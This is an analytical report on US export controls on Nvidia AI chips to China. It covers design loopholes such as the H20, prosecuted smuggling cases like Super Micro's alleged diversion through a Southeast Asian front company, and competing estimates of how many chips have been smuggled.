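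High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was a worse case. News of the plan to restrict it leaked nearly six months before the December 2024 rule, and Huawei used the time to stockpile about a year's supply, according to the Institute for Progress.

Nvidia also moved much faster than BIS. It had samples of the H20 by November 9, 2023, about three weeks after BIS announced the rule that the chip was designed to satisfy. BIS took another 17 months to restrict the H20. Reusing the H100's die saved Nvidia time. BIS had also consulted its technical advisory committees, through which it hears from industry, when it revised the limits, so companies may have had some idea what the new limits would be.

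### A loophole, or a limit working as written?

"Loophole" seems the right word for the A800 and H800. Nvidia sold them legally, but BIS wanted to limit China's ability to train advanced AI, and the rule failed to do that because, by BIS's own account, the chips it left uncontrolled were nearly as good for training as the ones it restricted.

The H20 is a harder case. BIS said it was revising the chip entry in 2023 to cover chips for AI training, and the H20 is much worse at training than the H100. The limits also hurt Nvidia. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel pointed out in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions* that an H20 cost more to make than an H100 because of its extra memory, yet sold for half the price. Tom's Hardware reported in *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* that a server with eight H20s went for about $200,000,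 against $280,000 for one with eight H800s, and that Huawei's 910B had become a serious competitor. The limits were roughly working, since a company free to sell what it liked would not use as much silicon as an H100 needs to make a chip with 15% of its computing power.

Companies changed how they build AI. Developers now use inference to generate training data and to let models practice on problems, and the newest models reason at length to improve their answers, which takes more inference still. A chip that BIS had reasonably left alone in 2023 therefore became useful for improving models as well as for serving customers. The Institute for Progress wrote in April 2025 that people working in the AI industry had known for almost a year that chips like the H20 would be crucial. BIS's mistake was mostly in not revising the limit, and if we count from when the industry knew, BIS was almost a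 year late, not 17 months.

The think tank also argues that many H20 sales were probably illegal anyway. A separate rule bars chips from any supercomputer in China, and BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can do 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. The think tank calculates that about 2,700 H20s would reach that speed, so buyers would have had to spread 1.3 million chips over some 500 clusters to stay legal. That calculation uses the H20's speed in a reduced-precision format. At the chip's slower true 32-bit speed, which the think tank also lists, the threshold would be about 4,500 chips and the number of clusters about 300, which is still hard to believe. But the size of the orders doesn't prove that any buyer built such a machine. The think tank's evidence that Tencent trained a large model on H20s is also thin, since the instructions Tencent published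 cover only the later fine-tuning. The government did cite the risk of supercomputer use when it imposed the license requirement.

### What would a better limit measure?

NVIDIA (2025) told investors that the April 2025 requirement covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of them. The Institute for Progress had made a similar proposal, to either add memory bandwidth to the existing limits or restrict every data center chip packaged with HBM that BIS already controls when sold separately. The second option is simpler and harder to design around, but the first is easier to adjust.

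Nvidia could still design a chip just below a memory limit, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China* relayed a report that it was preparing a weaker H20. But Nvidia gains less from this each time. In 2022 it could reduce the speed of links between chips and keep processing power, and in 2023 it could reduce processing power and keep memory. With limits on all three, the best legal chip would be mediocre in each.

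Buyers could make up for the H20's lower performance by buying more chips, since a limit on each chip raises the price of compute without capping the amount. Fewer than seven H20s match the arithmetic speed of one H100. The alternative is to limit each buyer's total, like the yearly allowance of 26.9 million TPP in the AI Diffusion Rule. If BIS had offered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent that allowance and counted H20s toward it, the three together could have bought about 34,000 of them a year.

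A sensible cap on total TPP would also count memory bandwidth. An allowance of 26.9 million TPP covers about 1,700 H100s or 11,400 H20s, and together the H20s have eight times the memory bandwidth of the H100s, so buyers who mainly wanted to run models would all choose H20s. A cap on the total would also be harder to enforce than a limit on each chip. BIS can check a chip against a datasheet before any are sold, but to enforce a total it has to know who is really buying, including through subsidiaries and front companies.

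## How are banned chips smuggled into China?

Smugglers evade the controls mainly by lying about who is buying the chips. In most of the cases that US prosecutors have brought since 2025, a company in a country that needed no license ordered the servers through an ordinary sale, and somebody then sent them on to China. Diversion means moving goods from their declared buyer or country to a forbidden one, and it becomes smuggling when done knowingly.

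The case with the most public detail concerns Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds AI servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, its Taiwan office head Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and the contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, whom they call a "fixer". Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges and Chang is still at large, so the claims below about their roles remain allegations. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it.

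### From the factory to the first buyer

Nvidia sells its chips mainly to server makers such as Super Micro, Lenovo and Gigabyte, which typically put eight in each machine. These companies then sell the servers to data center operators, directly or through distributors, so Nvidia may be two or three sales away from the final user. The main check at this stage is the seller's own compliance staff. They ask who will use the machines and where, have the buyer sign a certificate, and can hold the shipment if the answers look wrong.

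Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits as the orders grew, but the two men allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

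This check is weak because the seller profits from the sale it is supposed to question. About 5% of what Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from the alleged front company, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

Distributors may also take part in the smuggling. In November 2025, prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, charged four people with using a company called Janford Realtor, which had never handled a real estate deal, to buy chips for China. One of the four, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied the chips. He owned a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs (Fortune, 2025). If the charges are true, one of the smugglers controlled the distributor's compliance check.

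### What an honest seller can see

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, has admitted buying Nvidia chips for Chinese customers through his shell company, Hao Global. The Wire China traced the purchases through court documents. In October 2024, Hsu paid Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, which are circuit boards that carry up to eight chips each. He told Lenovo's compliance team that an American company would use them, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. Lenovo called the purchase a "standard U.S. domestic sale", which needs no export license. Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo knew about the buyer in Shenzhen.

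The payments for Hsu's next order show how little a seller can see. On January 15, 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on another 300 baseboards, an order worth $55.6 million. Lenovo was dealing with a Houston company that paid its deposit, and it would have needed Hao Global's bank records to learn where the money came from.

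Investigators who obtain payment records often find that the declared customer paid nothing. In August 2025 prosecutors charged the two operators of ALX Solutions, a California company, over at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Those companies never paid ALX, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, but businesses in Hong Kong and China did, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024.

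Nvidia can see even less than the server maker. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that "Nvidia could be doing perfect due diligence" and the chips could still leak if the server maker was careless.

### From the first buyer to China

Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand suited smugglers because US companies could sell advanced chips there without a license, unless the buyer was Chinese-owned or the seller knew the chips were going on to China. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports to these three countries, as well as Indonesia and Brazil, would need licenses unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

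Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, allegedly used the license-free route in 2023 and 2024 to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers. An FBI official said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) that Lui had allegedly sold them to the Chinese government. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* describes one purchase from the indictment, in which Lui ordered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million. The packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say one of his partners told a Malaysian government official by email soon afterwards that all 27 had gone on to China.

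The crates in Los Angeles contained the goods on their packing list and were going to a country for which no export license was needed. A customs officer who opened them would not have discovered the lie, which was about what would happen to the goods after they arrived.

Many of Company-1's servers went from American assembly lines to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1 in Southeast Asia, where a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in this way. Judging only from the dates, the smugglers may have been hurrying to beat the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have ended most license-free sales to the region. Companies were due to start complying with it on May 15. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, which draws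 on the research firm SemiAnalysis, names Alibaba as the recipient of this equipment, but the Justice Department named no Chinese customer in its press release.

Some banned chips reach China by routes outside Southeast Asia. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chip, which is newer than anything Washington has allowed China to buy. The accused allegedly set up shell companies, forged documents and declared Japan as the destination, and 74 of the servers reached China.

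Smugglers who ship straight from the United States have to disguise the goods themselves. BIS agents detained the first part of Hsu's second order when he tried to export it through Atlanta in February 2025. According to prosecutors, the network then sent chips to warehouses around New York, where workers covered the Nvidia labels with stickers for "SANDKYAN", a made-up brand. The paperwork listed the goods as "adapters" and the destination as Canada.

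A tip ended the operation. In May 2025, BIS sent an undercover agent to a New Jersey warehouse and quietly removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and wired a $1 million ransom to an account the government controlled. Grunewald said somebody had reported the shipment "out of the goodness of their heart", and that BIS should be able to pay for such information.

Once banned chips are in China, companies there can legally buy and resell them as long as somebody has paid the import duty, according to Ta Nea's *FT* (2025), a summary of a Financial Times investigation. From May 2025, distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces were supplying data center companies with Nvidia's B200, which was also banned. Many of the B200 servers came from Super Micro, although the Financial Times found no sign that the company knew where they had gone.

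### Why inspections miss the switch

BIS can send an officer abroad to check that a buyer still has its chips, and some manufacturers audit their customers. Company-1 allegedly prepared for both kinds of inspection with thousands of "dummy" servers that looked like Super Micro's but did not work.

In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at Company-1, but prosecutors allege that the real ones were already in China. On December 18, the day before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers and moving them to dummy servers and their boxes. Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered questions during the inspection.

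Dummy servers can fool inspectors because these inspections mostly consist of counting machines. A server that is switched off looks much like an empty case, and if its serial number is on a sticker, smugglers can loosen it with a hair dryer and move it to an empty case. Buyers also have an innocent reason to keep servers in boxes, since a data center can take longer to build than servers take to arrive. They usually know about the inspection in advance.

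An inspector could learn more by turning on randomly chosen machines and reading the identity each chip reports. This would take more time and skill, and BIS has few people to send. Jacobs noted in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that some legislators want chips to report their location. This would make it harder to pass off an empty case as a working server.

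Prosecutors charged the three men within about three months of the December deception. By then, though, the chips were in China, where no US court can order their return.

### An order that the checks stopped

Sellers can catch a front company if they question it closely. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, an Atlanta businessman, allegedly ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company for about $170 million. He claimed to represent a firm in Thailand and certified in writing that the servers were not going to China. In January 2024 he paid more than $20 million toward the order.

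He then asked the seller to add two partners, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, to an email thread about its compliance review. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and wrote that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai firm was on the thread. The chipmaker, whose products were in 600 of the servers, tried to verify the Thai user in February but could not. The sale fell through, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

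In April 2024 English allegedly went back to the same seller in the name of a second Thai company and ordered 500 servers. That order also failed, but prosecutors did not charge the three men until March 2026, and until then nothing prevented them from approaching a less careful seller. In a draft message he sent Zheng in March 2024, Kelly estimated the gains at "millions of dollars in profits per order". Zheng told him to leave out any mention of China.

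### Charges, pleas and convictions

Most of the sums in these cases are allegations, and some include goods that never left the United States, although newspapers often group the cases together as "smuggled chips".

| Case | Hardware and value | Alleged route | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | Servers with B200, H100 and H200 chips: $2.5 billion sold to the front company, at least $510 million of it sent to China in a few weeks of 2025 | United States, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
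| Earthmade, Los Angeles | Servers with A100 and H100 chips, over $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Lui indicted in September 2026 and arrested on October 1 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 B300 servers, 74 of which reached China | Japan as declared destination | Nine people charged in August 2026 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | About 7,000 H100 and H200 chips, $160 million, exported or stopped on the way | Singapore and Hong Kong; later Canada | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan pleaded not guilty |
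| Thai front companies, Atlanta | 1,250 servers ordered, none delivered | Thailand | Zheng, Kelly and English charged in March 2026 |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100 chips exported; 50 H200 chips and ten H100 supercomputers stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Singapore and Malaysia | Two people charged in August 2025 |

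Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports, and they received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Gong allegedly ran the relabeling, and Yuan allegedly organized the people who went to inspect the "stolen" chips. Both denied the charges and faced a jury trial in Houston.

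Sun's plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, which could matter a great deal to Liaw, who is due in court on May 3, 2027. A judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. His plea confirms that there was a conspiracy but does not prove what Liaw or Chang did. EconoTimes reviewed five of the US cases and noted that a court had excluded key evidence in one of them.

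The maximum penalty for violating the export control law is 20 years in prison, but sentences can be much lighter. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026). Prosecutors had charged the ALX pair in the same district, and this may be the same case.

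Headline amounts can be misleading, as the Justice Department's figures for the Tampa case show. The indictment covers four exports, but law enforcement stopped two of them. The 400 chips that got through were A100s, a 2020 model, and none of the newer chips arrived.

### Is smuggling a losing proposition?

Nvidia says that its checks are strict and that smuggled chips are a bad buy. Its spokesman John Rizzo called its export controls "rigorous" and said they extended to older chips on the secondary market (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). The company told The Wire China that cobbling together data centers from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", because data centers are complex and Nvidia doesn't support or repair restricted products. In May 2025 Jensen Huang dismissed worries about smuggling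 of Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, saying that a full system weighs nearly two tons and won't be going "in your pocket or your backpack" (Thomas, 2026, *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle*).

A rack of that kind turned up in Shanghai in November 2026. A Chinese company had offered its equipment, including a GB300 NVL72, which holds 72 Blackwell chips, as collateral for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan. Bloomberg found the serial number in the loan documents and matched it to the rack in a public warranty database, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Blackwell Tech Used At China Site Tied To Alice Huang*. The US government has never licensed these chips for China. Bloomberg could not establish how the rack got there, and the manufacturer, Gigabyte, declined to say who had bought it.

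The loan is also evidence against the economic part of Nvidia's argument. A bank accepted the equipment as security, and a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency financed a second Blackwell server at the same site. The lenders presumably expected the machines to keep some value without Nvidia's help.

The lack of repairs does raise costs. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the chips in a smuggled cluster fail each year and nobody can fix them. About 86% would still work after three years, so a buyer would need to start with about a sixth more chips to have enough working at that point. A buyer that badly wants compute might well pay for them. The extra cost could be higher for a system like the GB300 rack, in which 72 chips work as a unit and one fault may idle many of them.

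Chinese organizations have planned large projects around restricted chips. *Reuters* (2026) examined more than 150 Chinese documents, such as procurement notices and construction contracts, and found projects and agreements worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) that involved restricted Nvidia processors. The organizations included big technology firms, as well as universities and companies with local government backing. The total also covers buildings and power systems, and some of the projects exist only on paper. One site in Gansu province was to receive thousands of Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, but the reporters could not confirm delivery.

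Some of the chips in those documents may also be legal. Many of the projects use the H800, which Nvidia once sold legally, or the H200, whose export BIS now reviews case by case. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the H100. Operators do face some of the risks Nvidia describes, because a site designed for Nvidia's chips may need an expensive redesign if the supply runs out and it has to switch to Chinese ones.

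Nvidia's claim is strongest for the largest clusters. Lennart Heim, an independent policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Hsu's were unlikely to supply the hundred thousand or more chips that frontier developers want in one place. But useful clusters can be much smaller. The roughly 7,000 chips that Hsu set out to buy would have filled three clusters the size of the one DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model. In February 2026, Reuters quoted an anonymous US official as saying that DeepSeek may have trained a later model on Blackwell chips, though there was no public evidence for this.

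The Keelung case is the most awkward for Nvidia's defense of its checks. Prosecutors there described a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan, surnamed Zhang, as the "central figure", and this is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The prosecutors called Nvidia's and Super Micro's procedures "rigorous", the word Rizzo had also used, and said the accused had been "fully aware" of them, according to Engadget's *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*. If a court agrees, strict procedures will have failed because someone who knew them was helping the smugglers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who will report to both Huang and the board.

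A Chinese data center operator told the Financial Times that the controls would not keep Nvidia's best chips out of China and only created inefficiency and "huge profits" for the middlemen who took the risk. Buyers pay for those profits, so even when smuggling succeeds, they get fewer chips for their money than they would in an open market.

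## How many chips have been smuggled?

Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled, and published estimates range from a few hundred thousand to about two million. One of the few figures backed by a guilty plea is far smaller. According to Alan Hao Hsu's plea deal, hardware equal to about 1,776 H100s is believed to have reached China through his company. All larger figures rest on allegations, press investigations, customs records and guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected.

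Server makers record their own sales, but no registry tracks the chips after that, and Chinese companies that obtain smuggled ones have good reason to keep quiet. Investigators often find diverted chips by luck. Taiwanese authorities came across the Keelung network while investigating drug smugglers, according to Tom's Hardware, and Bloomberg found the Shanghai rack in loan paperwork. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported that Lava, an Israeli security firm, spotted 32 B300 chips on the state-owned company's network in the autumn of 2026. Lava found them because Nvidia's monitoring software was visible from outside, but it could not tell where the chips physically were.

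Early guesses were far too low. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected smugglers to bring in a few hundred controlled chips that year. They forecast 5,500 for 2025, with a range from 150 to 200,000, assuming that Chinese buyers tried to smuggle at scale and the US government took no new countermeasures. They had lowered the forecast partly because they sensed that large-scale smuggling is harder than it looks from afar. The best current estimate for 2025 is about 280,000 chips, above the top of their range.

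Analysts estimate the number of smuggled chips in three ways. They add up known cases and scale up the total to include undetected ones, count sellers and offers on the Chinese market, or look for goods that appear in one country's customs records but not in another's.

### Scaling up the known cases

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It starts with a dozen cases from indictments and news reports, ranging from a student with six chips to the Super Micro servers. The cases total about 282,000 H100e. Nearly 90% of that comes from two disputed cases, Super Micro (141,000) and Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation (111,000).

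Epoch AI then discounts the cases, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. For Super Micro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went on to China. For Megaspeed, it assumes between zero and 50,000 chips. The upper figure is the difference between the 136,000 Nvidia chips the company reportedly imported and the about 86,000 that Nvidia could account for at its sites. Epoch AI also applies a further discount, typically 20%, for errors in the reporting.

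The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI's middle guess is 25%. Its simulation draws thousands of random values for each of these inputs, but the midpoints alone give a similar answer:

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Super Micro, three-quarters of 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed, half of 111,000 | 55,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 |
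| Total | 191,000 |
| After the 20% discount | 153,000 |
| Divided by a detection rate of 25% | about 610,000 |

Epoch AI's own median by this method is 530,000. The table below uses the same 153,000 and changes only the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Implied total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1,530,000 |

Epoch AI's range for this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million H100e, and uncertainty about the detection rate alone would produce nearly all of it. Lowering the rate from 25% to 10% adds 920,000 H100e to the estimate, while raising it from 25% to 80% removes only 420,000.

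Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI used rates from studies of other crimes, in which authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than crimes such as drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but chip smuggling could also be hard to detect, since the Super Micro servers allegedly moved for many months before anyone was charged, and a smaller operation might never attract an audit.

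The method also handles new discoveries badly. With the detection rate fixed at 25%, each newly discovered 10,000 H100e adds 32,000 to the total, although the discovery might only mean that investigators have improved. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which used a similar simulation, raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Super Micro indictment, even though the flow of chips hadn't changed.

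### Counting sellers in China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a simulation of two routes. In one, shell companies order small lots from resellers. In the other, genuine cloud companies order in bulk from manufacturers and send some of the chips on to China. CNAS took inputs such as the number of shell companies and the size of their orders from news reports where it could.

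As supporting evidence, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing for separate cards. CNAS concluded that the sellers had about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers may exaggerate, and several brokers may advertise the same servers. The figure also covers stock on a single date, so it can't be compared directly with an estimate of a year's smuggling.

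Epoch AI used the market evidence to estimate the number of smuggled chips, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, which fits the more than 70 distributors The Wall Street Journal found that year and the nearly 100 stores The New York Times found. It assumed each seller sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and dividing by that share gives a total of about 145,000.

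The estimate depends most on how much sales vary between sellers, because one large dealer can sell more than dozens of small ones combined. Gate of the Era, for example, reportedly sold nearly $400 million worth of hardware in about three months of 2025. The seller count is also less certain for 2025, when fewer journalists reported one, so Epoch AI widened its range to 20–200. For the whole period, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

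Epoch AI's headline estimate of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025 combines the two methods, giving more weight to the known cases. Its range, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is narrower than either method's own because the simulation averages a random result from each, and the average is low only when both results are low. The narrower range would be justified if the methods' errors were independent. But the methods rely on some of the same news reports, and five cases appear on both of Epoch AI's lists, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

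### Do the estimates agree?

The three best-known estimates look fairly consistent. The ranges in brackets are meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| | 2024, H100e | 2025, H100e | Both years, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

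CNAS estimated 140,000 chips, which Epoch AI converted to the H100e figure in the table. That figure is lower because CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips were older A100s, each with less than a third of an H100's computing power. ChinaTalk treated all 140,000 as H100s.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modeled its count of sellers on CNAS's work. Grunewald helped write both the CNAS report and the 2023 forecast. All three groups also rely on the same few newspaper investigations and indictments, so an error in those would affect every estimate.

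The main disagreement is about which chips smugglers carried. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose B200 has roughly 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100. It estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while the compute they provided tripled.

### Comparing customs records

Trade statistics depend less on what smugglers tell reporters. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the two countries' trade in servers in 2024 and 2025. China reported $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

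Smuggling would explain the mismatch well. An exporter in Malaysia has to hide the goods from customs, but the buyer in China has a reason to declare them, because paying the import duty makes it legal to resell them there. On October 15, 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 30 servers, worth about $12 million, that exporters had declared as ordinary electronic goods. They had found another 72 in June. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the seizures linked to this network at just over $25 million, less than 1% of the $3.2 billion gap.

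At about $17,700 per H100e, the price of the Super Micro servers in Epoch AI's list, $3.2 billion would buy 180,000 H100e. At $25,000 per H100, the price in two other cases, it would buy 128,000. So this one route could account for a fifth to a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

Some of the gap has innocent explanations. Customs services usually record imports by the country where the goods were made and exports by the last destination known when they leave. If a company ships a Malaysian-made server to Hong Kong and a dealer there later sells it on to China, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. The international customs heading for computers covers laptops as well as AI servers. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is "consistent with" $3 billion of smuggled chips.

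Malaysia's imports are weaker evidence of smuggling. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reported, from Taiwanese data, that Malaysia bought $6.45 billion worth of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. But Malaysia has a data center boom, and buyers were also hurrying to order before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. The raw numbers are uncertain too, since TrendForce gives Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 as $2.4 billion, while Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* gives $1.9 billion.

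Individual shipping documents reveal much less smuggling than national totals do. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, sent to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips. C4ADS thinks these findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips named in the documents. Such a search can easily miss goods like the Shanghai rack. The rack's maker, Gigabyte, said on November 30 that it had legally delivered it to a Malaysian customer as a sample in late 2025 and had a signed promise that it would not be diverted, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*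 (2026).

### Larger numbers in late 2026

In November 2026 the news site The Information reported that a network around Megaspeed had moved at least 240,000 Nvidia chips to China since 2023. The chips, mostly H100s and H200s, were worth about $7.5 billion, according to Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang*. Epoch AI's earlier estimate had allowed for at most 50,000 chips.

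Replacing the Megaspeed entry in the worked example with 240,000 H100e doubles the total to about 1.2 million. The total could also stay at 610,000, which would mean that investigators and reporters have now found about half of all smuggling. The arithmetic doesn't show which is right.

There are also reasons to doubt that all 240,000 chips are in China. The $7.5 billion seems to include all $4.6 billion of Megaspeed's imports, although Nvidia says it located much of that hardware in Southeast Asia. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that the investigation describes both moving chips into China and renting out compute from data centers abroad, and that Reuters could not verify the allegations. Reuters later examined Megaspeed's internal records and found contracts for $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware but no evidence that the hardware had reached China, according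 to Dnews' *Θυγατρική της Alibaba συνδέεται με συμφωνίες δισεκατομμυρίων δολαρίων με τη Megaspeed*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

That month, SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, not counting the H20 and similar chips. It said the Commerce Department had come to a similar conclusion. SemiAnalysis published neither its method nor a chip count, but Tom's Hardware divided the power by each chip's rating and got 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. That would be between 2.1 million and 3.75 million H100e, well above the top of Epoch AI's range.

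But the conversion may overstate the number of chips. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, nearly twice what its AI chips use alone, because its processors, memory and fans also need power. If SemiAnalysis counted whole servers, 1.5 gigawatts would be nearly 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimate also stops at the end of 2025. If smuggling continued at that year's pace, Epoch's median would reach about 1.1 million H100e by November 2026, so the two estimates might be close. Price is another reason to be cautious about the higher conversions. At the price in the Super Micro case, 1.5 million B200s would have cost about $47 billion, whereas US officials think the trade is worth "billions of dollars", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

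Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress assumed smugglers would take 4% of the AI chips that American companies planned to make in 2026, or about 276,000. The 4% is an input to a projection, and nobody has observed it. If most of those chips are Blackwells, they would provide about 700,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's median for the previous two years combined.

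### Is that a lot?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI compute and about a third of China's. People can cite the global share to argue that the controls work or the Chinese share to argue that they have failed.

Nvidia gives an even lower figure. In October 2026 a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that diversion came to "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases" and called it "a drop in the bucket". That figure counts only what prosecutors have found. If they have found a quarter of the total, half a percent becomes 2%, which is not far from Epoch AI's estimate. Even 3% of the world's compute is a lot for one organization, and Epoch AI compares it with everything that xAI, a leading American AI developer, had at the time. However, the smuggled chips are spread among many Chinese buyers, and ChinaTalk doubts how useful they are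 for large clusters that Nvidia won't service.

The smuggled share of China's compute is more relevant for judging the controls, but less certain. The known smuggling cases equal about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself, which implies that those sources supplied roughly 1.15 million H100e. Adding the low, middle and high smuggling estimates to that total gives smuggled shares of 20%, 36% and 58%, so smuggling could be anything from a supplement to China's main source. The share also depends on what counts as China's compute. ChinaTalk includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so its estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100e is only 16% of a total of 2.8 million.

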